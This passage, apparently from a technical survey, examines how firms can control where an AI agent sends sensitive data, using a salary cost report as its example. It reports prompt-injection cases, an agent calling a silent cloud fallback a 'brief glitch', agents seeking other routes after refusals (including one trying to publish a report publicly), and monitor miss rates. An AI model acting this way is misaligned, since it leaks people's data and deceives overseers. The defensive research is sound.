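Guda and colleagues claim that the data reaching the model is no longer personal, which removes the residency duty at that point, but European law makes this less certain. For a firm that keeps the list, the placeholder still refers to an identifiable person. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, that such data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anybody. Whether a model provider has such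 means depends on what other data it holds. If the firm's agent had sent the provider a staff list the week before, "Analyst 3, 100 hours, Lisbon office" might be easy to identify. The firm would be wise to keep a legal ground for the transfer even after redaction.

Ontario Power Generation uses a local model for one part of the work. When an agent needs information from a chart or diagram, the system sends the image to a vision model in Canada, which returns the information as text to the main model. De Costa and colleagues say that the Canadian model reasons less well in general but is good enough to extract figures from a picture. The consulting firm could similarly have a small model on its own server read the salary table and return one project total. This works only if the sensitive data is confined to a separable part of the task and the local model does that part reliably.

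Agents also make unplanned connections, for example when one tool calls another. *Geographically Constrained AI Agent Execution via Signed Policy Tokens* (Start and Lunney, 2026) proposes attaching to each request a signed token that specifies where the data may be processed. Software in the agent's runtime environment intercepts each outgoing call and checks its destination against the token. Because of the signature, neither the model nor a hidden instruction can add a country undetected.

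The check depends on the software knowing where a destination is. A server with a European address may pass the request to a model in another region, and the token cannot stop that unless the next system also reads it. The method works best when one organisation runs all the services in the chain, or when they have all agreed to honour the tokens.

### A silent switch to a cloud model

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, tested what happens when an agent meant to work locally receives more input than its model can take in. Their agents controlled the lights, switches and sensors of a real home, and one ran on an Android phone. When they sent that agent a 109-kilobyte file of sensor readings, its model returned an error and its software automatically sent the work to Anthropic's cloud service.

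The user got no notice. The messages between the agents looked the same as before, and the agent itself reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers found out what had happened because they were recording network traffic:

| Measurement | Normal operation | After the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Data packets to and from the phone | 190 | 434 |
| Lookups of the address of Anthropic's service | 0 | 10 |
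| Notice to the user | Not applicable | None |

The paper presents this as a switch from a local model to the cloud, but its equipment list says the phone's agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts, and its system overview says model requests went to cloud providers over the internet. The readings may therefore have been leaving the home all along, and the overload may only have changed which company received them. The paper also doesn't establish that the readings went to a foreign country, because it names the service but not the location of the machines that ran the model. It describes one forced overload, which shows that a silent switch can happen but not how often.

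The design fault still matters for residency. Programmers add a backup provider so that a task can finish, and the backup receives the same prompt as the first provider. An outsider could trigger the switch deliberately. For example, the firm's opponent could send a letter with hundreds of pages of attachments. If they exceeded the European model's limit, the harness might send the salary table to whichever model came next on its list.

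Operators can prevent this by giving each kind of data its own list of backups in permitted places and having the task stop if none is available. An allow-list at the gateway adds a second barrier, since the lookup of an unapproved address would fail and leave a record. Dey's design also has backups that are meant to respect residency, but no requests failed in the benchmark, so it didn't test whether they do.

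### When the agent turns the data into a summary

The GDPR's transfer rules apply to a summary if it still contains information about an identifiable person. A statement that a named analyst's 100 hours cost €5,800 is personal data, just like the salary table, even if it is translated or paraphrased. A total for a large project team may not relate to any identifiable person, in which case Chapter V no longer applies to it. With only six analysts, the firm first has to check that the total does not reveal anyone's pay. If the report contains personal data, Article 44 also covers onward transfers, so conditions would still apply if the lawyer in New York passed it to an expert in India.

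Information-flow control gives a stricter answer because it follows sources. The firm could add permitted places to its labels and combine them as it combines permitted readers. If the client file may be processed in the EU and the United States but the salary table only in the EU, a report made from both has the label

{EU, US} ∩ {EU} = {EU}.

The label would keep even a harmless project total in Europe until somebody with authority loosened the label. The GDPR doesn't require this, but a contract may. If the firm has promised its client to keep all client data "and anything derived from it" in the EU, the promise also covers a summary with no personal data. The provider's commitment is usually narrower. It may cover the answers that the provider stores, but not a report that the harness saves somewhere else.

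When the Canadian company's vision model turns a chart into text, the text contains the same figures and is no less sensitive. The main model that receives the text therefore has to satisfy the same rule about location as the vision model.

When a firm redacts its prompts, the finished report can still contain personal data that the model never received. Suppose the firm sends an American model only placeholders, and the draft comes back with a line for "Analyst 3". The harness then puts the real name back in before the partner reads it. The report is now personal data for any reader, and sending it to New York needs its own legal ground, whatever the firm concluded about the redacted prompt.

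## After the transfer: conditions that bind the recipient

Once the cost report is on the lawyer's computer, the consulting firm's gateways and labels can no longer control it. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot reverse such a transfer alone. It needs the recipient's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human or legal speed. The firm can still set conditions, for example that the lawyer uses the report only for the billing dispute and deletes it when the case ends. Usage control covers such conditions and how to enforce them. Usage control matters more if the lawyer's office has its own agents, since one of them could copy the report into an archive or pass it to an expert within seconds.

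### Conditions that software can read

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard for writing such conditions in a form that programs can evaluate. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy is a group of rules about an asset, such as a file. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a duty requires one. Constraints narrow the rules, for example to a purpose or a date. In simplified form, a policy for the cost report might be:

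```
asset:         cost-report.pdf
from:          consulting firm
to:            law firm
permission:    use
  constraint:  purpose is the billing dispute
prohibition:   distribute
duty:          delete
  constraint:  no later than 30 June 2027
```

*Extending the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary* (2026) gives an example in which a university clinic in Leipzig transfers an X-ray image to an institute in Koblenz. The policy names both organisations, limits the purpose to medical, rehabilitation and nursing research, and lists consent as the legal basis. It omits the obligations that German health data law attaches to such research, although an ODRL duty could express them.

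Two programs may interpret the same policy differently. If the lawyer files the report with a court, one program might treat this as permitted use and another as forbidden distribution. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) explains that very different applications have adopted ODRL, each with its own account of what a program should check. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes a server that decides access from ODRL policies, whose developers had to invent their own ways of resolving conflicts between rules. A W3C group is working on a common method.

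*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* also proposes that software compare the recipient's request with the provider's policy before the transfer. If the law firm has to keep case files for six years, its request would conflict with the deletion date, and both sides would find out while they could still negotiate.

### Data spaces and the contract behind the policy

European industries and public bodies are setting up data spaces, in which organisations keep data on their own systems and share it under common rules. Each participant runs a connector, a program that offers data, negotiates terms and carries out transfers. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) describes how the recipient finds an offer through a catalogue service and then negotiates the terms of use with the provider. These terms are now usually written in ODRL.

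*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines Eclipse Dataspace Components, the connector software behind Catena-X, the car industry's data space. The connector enforces only some of an agreement's terms. It refuses transfers that the agreement does not allow and can stop one that is under way. It does not alter the data or do anything with it after delivery, so it cannot carry out a term that requires removing names or deleting a file after thirty days. The recipient complies with such terms because it has signed a contract and the provider can sue.

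*Developing an Operational Model* (2026) describes stricter controls in a data space for vocational education. Providers choose restrictions from templates, and an engine checks every request for data against them. A log, which providers can inspect at any time, records who did what with which data. This works while people use the data through systems that the engine controls, but if someone copies the data into a spreadsheet, the engine can't check how that copy is used.

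Agents are starting to take part in data spaces. According to *130 AI Agents*, a rulebook chapter from the International Data Spaces Association, an agent may be able to negotiate access and agree to a data usage contract without its organisation first joining the data space by hand. In *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*, Turkmayali (2026) writes that an agent can do everything a human participant does in a data space, but faster and without pause. Turkmayali considers the existing mechanisms sufficient if organisations make each agent's identity, scope, tool access and records explicit.

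Lee and Lee also want to build on existing mechanisms, but they stress that an agent is not a party to the contract. An agent has no legal personality, may exist for only a few minutes, and can delegate to agents that the provider has never heard of. The contract still binds the law firm, although the lawyer may not know where an agent has put the report.

They therefore tested whether software could carry out a duty before the data reaches the recipient's model. Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that names the exporter and the buyer. The agreement requires the provider to remove these names. In one set-up, this duty existed only as an instruction to the model. In the other, a program turned the duty into a filter on the tool call's result. Across 105 cases with protected names, the names reached the model in every case without the filter and in none with it.

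The first result follows from the design, because an instruction to a model cannot remove anything from the model's input. In the seven cases where the filter failed, the name was outside its own field, such as in a free-text remark. The cost report would cause the same problem, since its sentences mix names and figures.

A separate study tested nine model set-ups that had only the instruction. The final answer revealed a protected name in 52 of 895 attempts to extract one. In 27 of those 52, the model refused the request but quoted the name in its refusal.

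### When an agent writes the policy

Few people can write ODRL, so researchers have begun to generate it. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) uses a language model to turn an expert's plain-language description into a policy. Other systems generate mappings from the columns in one organisation's table to the shared vocabulary of a data space. Lee and Lee inspected four systems that generate policies or vocabularies and mappings. All four measured the quality of the output, but none had a step in which a person or a rule decided whether the output could take effect.

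That step matters because a connector enforces whatever policy an organisation publishes. An agent that can publish a policy sets the rules for agents like itself, which Lee and Lee call the authorship hazard. An attacker could exploit this by hiding an instruction in a column name that the drafting agent reads. Lee and Lee would let agents draft policies but not publish them. A person would approve each draft, and the publishing system would require a single-use approval for that exact text, much like the partner's signed release of the cost report.

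The approver still has to notice a bad draft. To see how easily one could slip through, Lee and Lee made 90 single changes to their trade agreement and compared its decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after each change. Seventy-five changes altered what somebody could do or weakened a duty. Lee and Lee deliberately chose harmful changes, so this result does not estimate how often agents write bad policies.

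Six of the changes only moved a field into a less sensitive class and left the policy text untouched. For example, the agreement requires removing all fields in the "identities" class. If a draft reclassifies the buyer's name as a public trade fact, the same rule removes two names instead of three. To an approver, this could look like a label correction.

Lee and Lee also tested programs that pick out drafts for closer review:

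| What the program flags | Harmful changes to the policy text missed, of 69 | Harmful reclassifications missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on a list of risky edits, read literally | 33 | 6 |
| Any loosening of the policy text | 0 | 6 |
| Any loosening of the text, and any reclassification | 0 | 0 |

The strictest version also flagged all 15 changes that had no effect, while the literal reading flagged two. Flagging only sends a draft to more careful reviewers, and the study did not test whether they would reject it. In simulations of a central review office, one approver could serve 20 to 138 participants, depending on how many drafts the participants submitted. The consulting firm could apply the same principle to its own labels. If an agent may propose that salary totals count as public, a person should have to confirm the change, even when the release policy stays the same.

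### Encrypted files and conditional keys

A contract helps the firm after a breach. Encryption lets it withhold the report until the recipient's machine has met certain conditions. The process would go like this:

1. The firm's software encrypts the report with a new random key.
2. It encrypts that key so that only a key service, a server the firm trusts, can recover it. It packs the encrypted report, the encrypted key and the policy into one file. A code computed from the policy and the random key would reveal any attempt to substitute a looser policy.
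3. The file travels by ordinary email. Anyone can copy it, but nobody can read it without the key.
4. When the lawyer opens the file, her software contacts the key service, which sends back a number it has never used before.
5. The lawyer's processor hashes the software running in a protected part of its memory. It then signs a statement containing this hash, the service's number and the hash of a public key that the software has just created. This signed evidence is called attestation.
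6. The service checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the number is its own, and that the software is on its list of approved programs. It also checks the lawyer's identity and the policy.
7. If every check succeeds, the service encrypts the report's key with the software's public key and sends it. Otherwise it withholds the key.
8. The software decrypts the report and applies the policy, for example by displaying the pages without letting the lawyer save or forward them.

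The number in step 4 prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The public key in step 5 prevents an attacker from using a genuine machine's statement to make the service send the report's key to a different machine.

The Trusted Data Format, an open format that originated at the US National Security Agency, packages files in a similar way. Each file contains the encrypted content and a manifest with the policy, the encrypted key and the address of the key service. The service normally decides whether to release the key based on who is asking and their attributes, such as employer or security clearance. It would also need the attestation steps to check whether the reader's software will respect the policy.

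The service can record every request for a key, so the firm would know when the lawyer first opened the report. But she can't open it if the service is down or she has no connection, as might happen in a courtroom.

This process does not stop a person who can read the report from copying it. The lawyer can photograph the screen or write down the €5,800. If software releases text to an agent, the agent can paraphrase it in a new message, which has no encryption or policy unless the software around the agent adds them.

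### Attestation for agents in the cloud

The recipient may itself be an agent on a cloud company's machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for this case. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company cannot read it. It runs the model on a graphics processor with similar protection.

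In Omega, the user checks the attestation directly, without a separate key service, before sending any requests. The user sends a fresh number and receives a signed statement that covers the virtual machine, the graphics processor and a new public key. If the statement is correct, the two sides agree on a shared key, and the user encrypts every request with it. After each task, Omega returns a second statement linking the result to the user's input, the agent, the model and the policy in force. If the law firm ran its agent this way, the consulting firm could check the software and its policy before sending the report.

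Bodea and colleagues measured these times on a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting one input and its output | about 0.2 seconds |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | 0.04 seconds |

Omega can store most of the attestation results and reuse them. Apart from attestation, its agents took on average 7% longer than agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than agents in containers, which are lighter because they share one operating system. This delay would hardly matter for a cost report. However, the tested prototype lacked the design's verified start-up and the hardware barriers that separate the agents from the software supervising them. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add at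 most 0.03% to the running time, but they have not yet tested whether the barriers work.

The policy engine is outside the agents' control and checks each tool call and message. In five groups of simulated attacks, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded without the engine and none succeeded with it. However, the researchers wrote a policy to match each attack, and in one group the defence was to ask the user for confirmation. Attestation can show the consulting firm which policy is running, but somebody still has to judge whether that policy forbids enough. Attestation also identifies the model, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to a hidden instruction.

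Omega's design assumes the cloud company may be an attacker, but excludes physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. These exclusions are reasonable if the agent runs in a large data centre, but less so if the law firm owns the server, because the people with physical access then work for the party the policy is supposed to restrict.

### Handoffs between organisations' agents

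Suppose the lawyer hires an accounting expert, and her agent passes the task to the expert's agent. *ToolMinimize* (2026) notes that the user in such a chain has consented only to the first agent's practices. Reid and colleagues describe how data can then arrive without the customer consent or duty of confidentiality that previously covered it. They recommend that each agent keep a separate working context for each outside party, so that details from one client's case don't end up in a message to another.

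They also recommend giving the sending agent placeholders instead of real values. The agent writes about "Analyst 3", and separate software fills in only the values the recipient is allowed to have. In *SlotGuard* (2026), each placeholder shows the type of value and stays the same throughout the task, so a model can link passages about the same person, which it couldn't do if the names were blacked out.

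In *AOHP* (2026), a protected store called a vault holds the real values and can compare or combine them. If the result is still sensitive, the agent receives another placeholder. SlotGuard and AOHP hide values within one user's system, but a firm could extend the idea to outsiders. The expert's agent might ask the firm's vault whether the salary costs exceed €50,000 and receive only a yes or no. The firm would have to limit the number of questions, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a salary.

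Permissions can also shrink as agents hand a task to one another. In *AgentCap* (2026), a token that one agent derives for another must name the same action and resource as the original. It may not allow more calls or last longer than the original, and each handoff reduces the number of further handoffs allowed. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a token broker that also prevents permissions from growing. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that the default software allowed, including the use of a stolen token.

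AgentCap's tokens have a public-key signature, which the expert's firm could check for itself. The broker signs and checks its tokens with the same secret, so an outside firm would have to either ask the broker to check each time or hold the secret, which would also let it forge tokens.

In token systems like these, the agent that holds a permission decides how much of it to pass on. Lee and Lee want the data's owner to help decide too. The agreement would limit which fields a helper agent may read, for what purpose, and how many handoffs away from the original recipient it may be. In their trade example, the limits would allow a helper to look up a product's customs code but not to investigate the buyer, because that requires the buyer's name.

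They have not tested the ceiling and acknowledge a gap in it. If the first agent lawfully holds some data, it can paste that data into the helper's instructions, and the system that checks permissions receives no request. To catch this, a gateway would have to inspect messages between the two agents, or both organisations would have to track labels in the same way. ODRL can require a recipient to pass on given terms with a file, but it has no term that limits delegation when a second agent works on the file where it is already stored.

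### Withdrawing access after delivery

Revoking a permission takes effect only when a system checks whether the permission is still valid. A key service can refuse the next request for a key, and a vault can stop supplying the real value behind a placeholder. If the lawyer's software already has the key, or the expert's agent already has the real value, the recipient may not need to make another request, and the revocation would then have no effect.

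Even where checks continue, their timing matters. A valid signature proves what the issuer originally allowed, and AgentCap's gateway therefore checks separately whether anyone has revoked the token. Lee and Lee measured how long a client continued to allow actions after the provider had revoked an agreement:

| What the client did | First refusal | Actions allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|
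| Checked for revocation before every action | 0.03 seconds | 0 |
| Reused each answer for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 99 |
| Reused each answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 591 |
| Read only the agreement before every action | None in 30 seconds | 439 |

The last client failed because the connector records revocations in a separate register and leaves the agreement unchanged. Checking before every action added about a second to a plan of fifty steps. That delay is acceptable for a report on salaries, but the agent must also stop whenever it cannot reach the checking system.

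After revocation, the firm can ask the lawyer to delete her copy, but deletion is hard to confirm. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) explains that vector databases, which many agents use as long-term memory, often mark a record as deleted without removing it. Full removal takes a separate, resource-intensive clean-up. If somebody has trained a model on the report, its contents may influence the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Removing that influence requires complex techniques called machine unlearning. The firm would do better to forbid training in the contract, before it sends the report, and to agree with the law firm on a joint response to any leak.

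## Combining the controls in a single transfer

The contract and the encrypted file help only if the firm has sent the right report to the right person. The table shows the cost report's path from the analyst's request until the lawyer opens it.

| Step | Check | Evidence | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst gives the agent the task | May she start this kind of task? | Her sign-in and the task template | The agent gets no credential and does not start |
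| The agent opens the client file and six salary rows | Does the task cover these records? | The credential and the owners' rules | The agent gets no data and reports what is missing |
| The harness sends a prompt to the model | May data with this label go to this endpoint? | The label's permitted places and the endpoint's address | The task stops, without switching to another provider |
| The agent hands the draft to the compliance department's agent | May that agent read everything in the message? | The draft's label and the second agent's credential | Software replaces salary-based figures with placeholders |
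| The agent asks to release the report | Does this version reveal too much, and is this the right lawyer? | The frozen copy, its sources, the DLP results and the firm's directory | The label stays, and a revised report needs a new request |
| The mail gateway prepares to send | Does the message match a valid, unused approval? | Hashes, signature, recipient, expiry time and single-use number | The gateway holds the message until the partner signs again |
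| The lawyer opens the file | Is she the named reader, on approved software? | Her identity and her machine's attestation | The key service withholds the key |

The draft's label bars the compliance department's agent from reading the draft as it stands. If the agent only checks wording and format, a copy with placeholders is enough. If it also has to check the total, someone with authority must first loosen the label for that agent.

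The facts behind an approval must still hold when the message leaves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three products. In 12 of them, an agent could do something that its approval did not cover. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The mail gateway guards against both problems by comparing hashes and checking the lawyer's appointment again just before it sends the message.

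If the directory does not respond, the software cannot determine whether the lawyer still works for the firm. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) warns against treating a failed lookup as an answer. It requires the system to hold back or pass the case to a person, and to name the missing item.

*Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that can hold an agent's actions while it decides whether to allow them, notes that the agent has to learn of a refusal, or it will continue as if the message had gone out. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents by design look for another path when they are denied permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it.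 The firm therefore has to close the other routes. It also has to give the agent few details about a refusal, because Garby and colleagues found that repeated refusals can reveal a secret bit by bit.

### Which failures each control catches

| Failure | Would catch it | Would not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient: the agent picks the firm's former lawyer from the directory | The label check, if she is not a permitted reader. The mail gateway, if the partner signed for the right lawyer | Egress control, DLP, and any rule that accepts every address in the directory |
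| Hidden instruction: a letter tells the agent to email the salary table to the client | The label check, a list of approved recipients, signed release, and DLP if the agent copies the table openly | Access control, because the agent may read the table. Egress control, because the mail server is on its list |
| Paraphrased secret: "nearly a hundred thousand a year" | The label check, or a partner who notices | DLP patterns and hashes, egress control, the gateway's signature check |
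| Altered file: a total changes after the partner signs | The hash comparison | Access control, egress control, DLP, labels |
| Wrong region: the harness switches to a model outside the EU | An allow-list of regional endpoints, or labels that list permitted places | DLP, signed release of the finished report, a residency setting for storage only |
| Misuse by the recipient: the lawyer uses the report in another case | Nothing before delivery. The contract gives the firm a claim, and a key service can refuse later requests | Every control that acts before delivery |

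*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests 50 cases like the one in the top row. Each wrong value came from trusted material, for example the legal team's address from the company directory when the user had asked for their manager. A check on where the value came from let all 50 through. The paper's system, which also compares each recipient, file path or server address with what the user asked for, stopped all 50 and let 50 ordinary tasks finish. A rule that the value must appear word for word in the request also stopped all 50, but it refused 16 ordinary tasks where the user had written a description such as "my manager". The system was given a correct list of what each user had authorised, so the test does not show how well software can work this out from a request.

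An instruction that only changes the report's contents is harder to catch. In the main test, Ameur and colleagues stopped all 134 attacks on recipients, paths and similar values, but 24 of 32 attacks on the content of messages, files and calendar entries succeeded. If the client's letter makes the agent understate the hours, the report still goes to the right lawyer and matches the signed hash. To catch the error, a person or program would have to recalculate the total from the time sheets.

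### One unchecked tool

The table assumes complete mediation, meaning every path goes through the checks. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists this as one of three classical properties of a reference monitor, the component that decides on every access. The other two are that the parties it restricts cannot tamper with it, and that people can analyse and test it.

Suppose the firm adds a calendar tool so that the agent can arrange calls with the lawyer. An invitation has a guest list and a free-text description. The firm's mail service also runs its calendar, so the egress gateway already allows the connection. If nobody has connected the new tool to the release check, a hidden instruction can make the agent invite an outside address and paste the salaries into the description. The hash comparison and the partner's signature still work for email, but the invitation bypasses them. Even without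 an attacker, the agent might find this route after the gateway refuses its email.

Developers can easily overestimate how much their controls cover. An earlier version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls inside the operating system's kernel, claimed to cover all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The current version withdraws the claim because a new count found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through a check.

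A check below the tool level can cover paths that nobody listed. *AgentBouncer* (2026) inspects system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, before the kernel carries them out, so it can stop a harmful action hidden inside an approved tool. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the kernel lets a tool connect over the network only to the gate that does the checking. The paper also uses a program to search the code for calls that bypass the gate, but it misses calls inside third-party software.

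The kernel usually cannot determine who will receive an email, and neither can a gateway that checks only domains. The firm therefore needs the kernel to force all traffic through a gateway that can read emails and invitations.

Even if every action passes its own check, the actions can together break a policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of agent runs constructed to do this. The models approved almost all of the runs when shown one at a time, and flagged them when shown both. The two monthly totals that reveal a newcomer's salary are a similar case, so the release check needs access to earlier releases.

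### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of forbidden transfers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 10% and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the checks always fail together:

share missed by both = 0.01 + 0.09 × φ

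Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks miss the same action, using 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, almost five times the expected 1.1%. The median φ for pairs of judges was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether a judge's request for human review counts as a catch. In the example, these values would put the joint miss rate at 4 to 5%.

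Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing vendors either. Improving one check can also fail to improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

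Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks. Such an attacker would look for cases that every check misses, so the average would be a poor guide to the result. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from outside their main subject area. If their errors are independent of a judge's, they would still catch only about half of what the judge misses.

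A second DLP product would therefore be a poor purchase for the consulting firm, because two products that match patterns and copied text would both miss "nearly a hundred thousand a year". A label check would stop that phrase because it does not depend on the wording. If somebody mislabelled the salary column, DLP might still detect the copied figures.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Whether a report tells the lawyer more than she needs depends on the report's purpose. Specialists disagree about whether a language model should be allowed to decide such questions.

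Help Net Security reports that the specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute write that "the model is never the control". Their main argument is that an attacker can persuade a model but not a rule that runs outside it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that a rule engine can block everything when it fails, and *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that model decisions can vary between runs, even on similar tasks. Lee and Lee reject any component that makes inferences at the point of enforcement. The strongest evidence for this view is Lan and colleagues' test, in which an allow-list stopped every leak and an instruction to the model did not.

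Claude Code's auto mode takes the other approach, with a classifier reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the miss rate as 81%, compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real traffic. However, many of the risky actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier. That part of the result is a failure of mediation and provides little evidence about the model's judgement.

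Model judgement can help where fixed rules fall short. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed enforcement can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one. Rules that are too strict also stop useful work, as Shim and colleagues found when they replaced FlowSeal's model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient.

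Anthropic has published the strongest figures for this side. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where human testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic makes the product and paid for the study. A 7% miss rate is also too high for salaries if the classifier is the only control. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running the product in isolated environments.

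Most designs combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. AgentBouncer applies a preset profile and uses a model to assess the remaining requests. Tran and colleagues would send clear cases to fixed rules and reserve a model for those that depend on context. For the cost report, the safest combination is a model that can flag problems but cannot approve the transfer. It might flag an analyst's name as unnecessary to the partner, who has to read the report anyway. If the model misses something or follows a hidden instruction, the fixed checks on the recipient, region and signature still apply. This works less well for a firm whose agents send hundreds of messages a day. Without a person to review each message, the model would have to approve transfers, and its errors would cause leaks wherever the rules have gaps.

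### Tired approvers, delays and lost work

In an Anthropic study of approval fatigue, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and testers had refused only six of those. On those figures, having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

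A partner who reads one report may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests, and a release request for a whole report is more like a plan than a single request.

Outside evidence also suggests that poorly designed approval requests are a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

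Asking people to write rules in advance may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. People who set standing rules got an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18.0. But they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than a model reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the requests.

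*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In its tests with simulated approvers, each approval covered one exact effect, and ordinary tasks needed 0.75 requests on average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests using response times, edits, rejections and planted test cases to measure whether approvers actually review what they approve. The firm could plant a test case by occasionally giving the partner a report that reveals an analyst's pay, and block its delivery whatever the partner decides.

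Automated checks add seconds to each task. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a guard based on an editable policy tree with a language model acting as judge, and no attack fully succeeded against either. In this test the guard was faster, taking 1.33 seconds per ordinary task compared with 4.80 for the judge, but agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with the guard (79.7%) than with the judge (89.1%).

Wrong refusals accumulate because any check can stop a transfer. If each of the seven steps in the cost report's journey wrongly refused 2% of legitimate reports, and the errors were independent, about 13% (1 − 0.98⁷) would be refused at some step. Sending doubtful cases to a person prevents some wrong refusals. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, the system let through only 14 of 30 legitimate requests on its own, and 28 when it could ask the user. The second figure assumes that the user always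 answers correctly, which is doubtful given the evidence on fatigue. The controls also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, developers may switch off the protection altogether if rules become too narrow.

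### Reconstructing the transfer afterwards

If an analyst's salary turns up in the opponent's court papers, the release receipts cover only what went through the mail gateway. To trace any other route, the firm needs records of the whole transfer, joined by one task identifier. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, lists what such a record should contain. Applied to the cost report, the list looks like this:

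| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Who asked for what? | The analyst's identity, her request and the permissions in force at the time |
| What went into the report? | The files the harness opened, with their versions and labels |
| Where did data go before the release? | Every model endpoint and its region, every message to another agent, every tool call |
| Which checks ran? | The policy and its version, the evidence and its age, the result and the reason, including refusals |
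| What left the firm? | The hashes of the report and email, the recipient and the signed approval |
| What happened next? | The delivery report, or a note that the outcome is unknown, and any later withdrawal of access |

The record must also include the version of every model that made a decision. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different model version from the one requested. For 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the version recorded with each call. An investigator can rerun a fixed rule with the same policy and evidence and expect the same result, but a model may answer differently the second time, so the firm has to save the model's original answer.

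Full prompts would help an investigator, but they contain the salaries. The firm can store the prompts separately, under the same access rules as the salary table, and put only a reference in the record. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, as in *Causality Laundering*, so that changes are detectable. Somebody could still delete the latest entries unnoticed unless the firm regularly saves the newest hash on another system.

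Sure warns that logs can prove what happened without proving that a control held. When the evidence for the record is incomplete, Sure recommends that the system fail safely, for example by holding the action or passing it to a person. The mail gateway should therefore hold the message if it cannot write its receipt.
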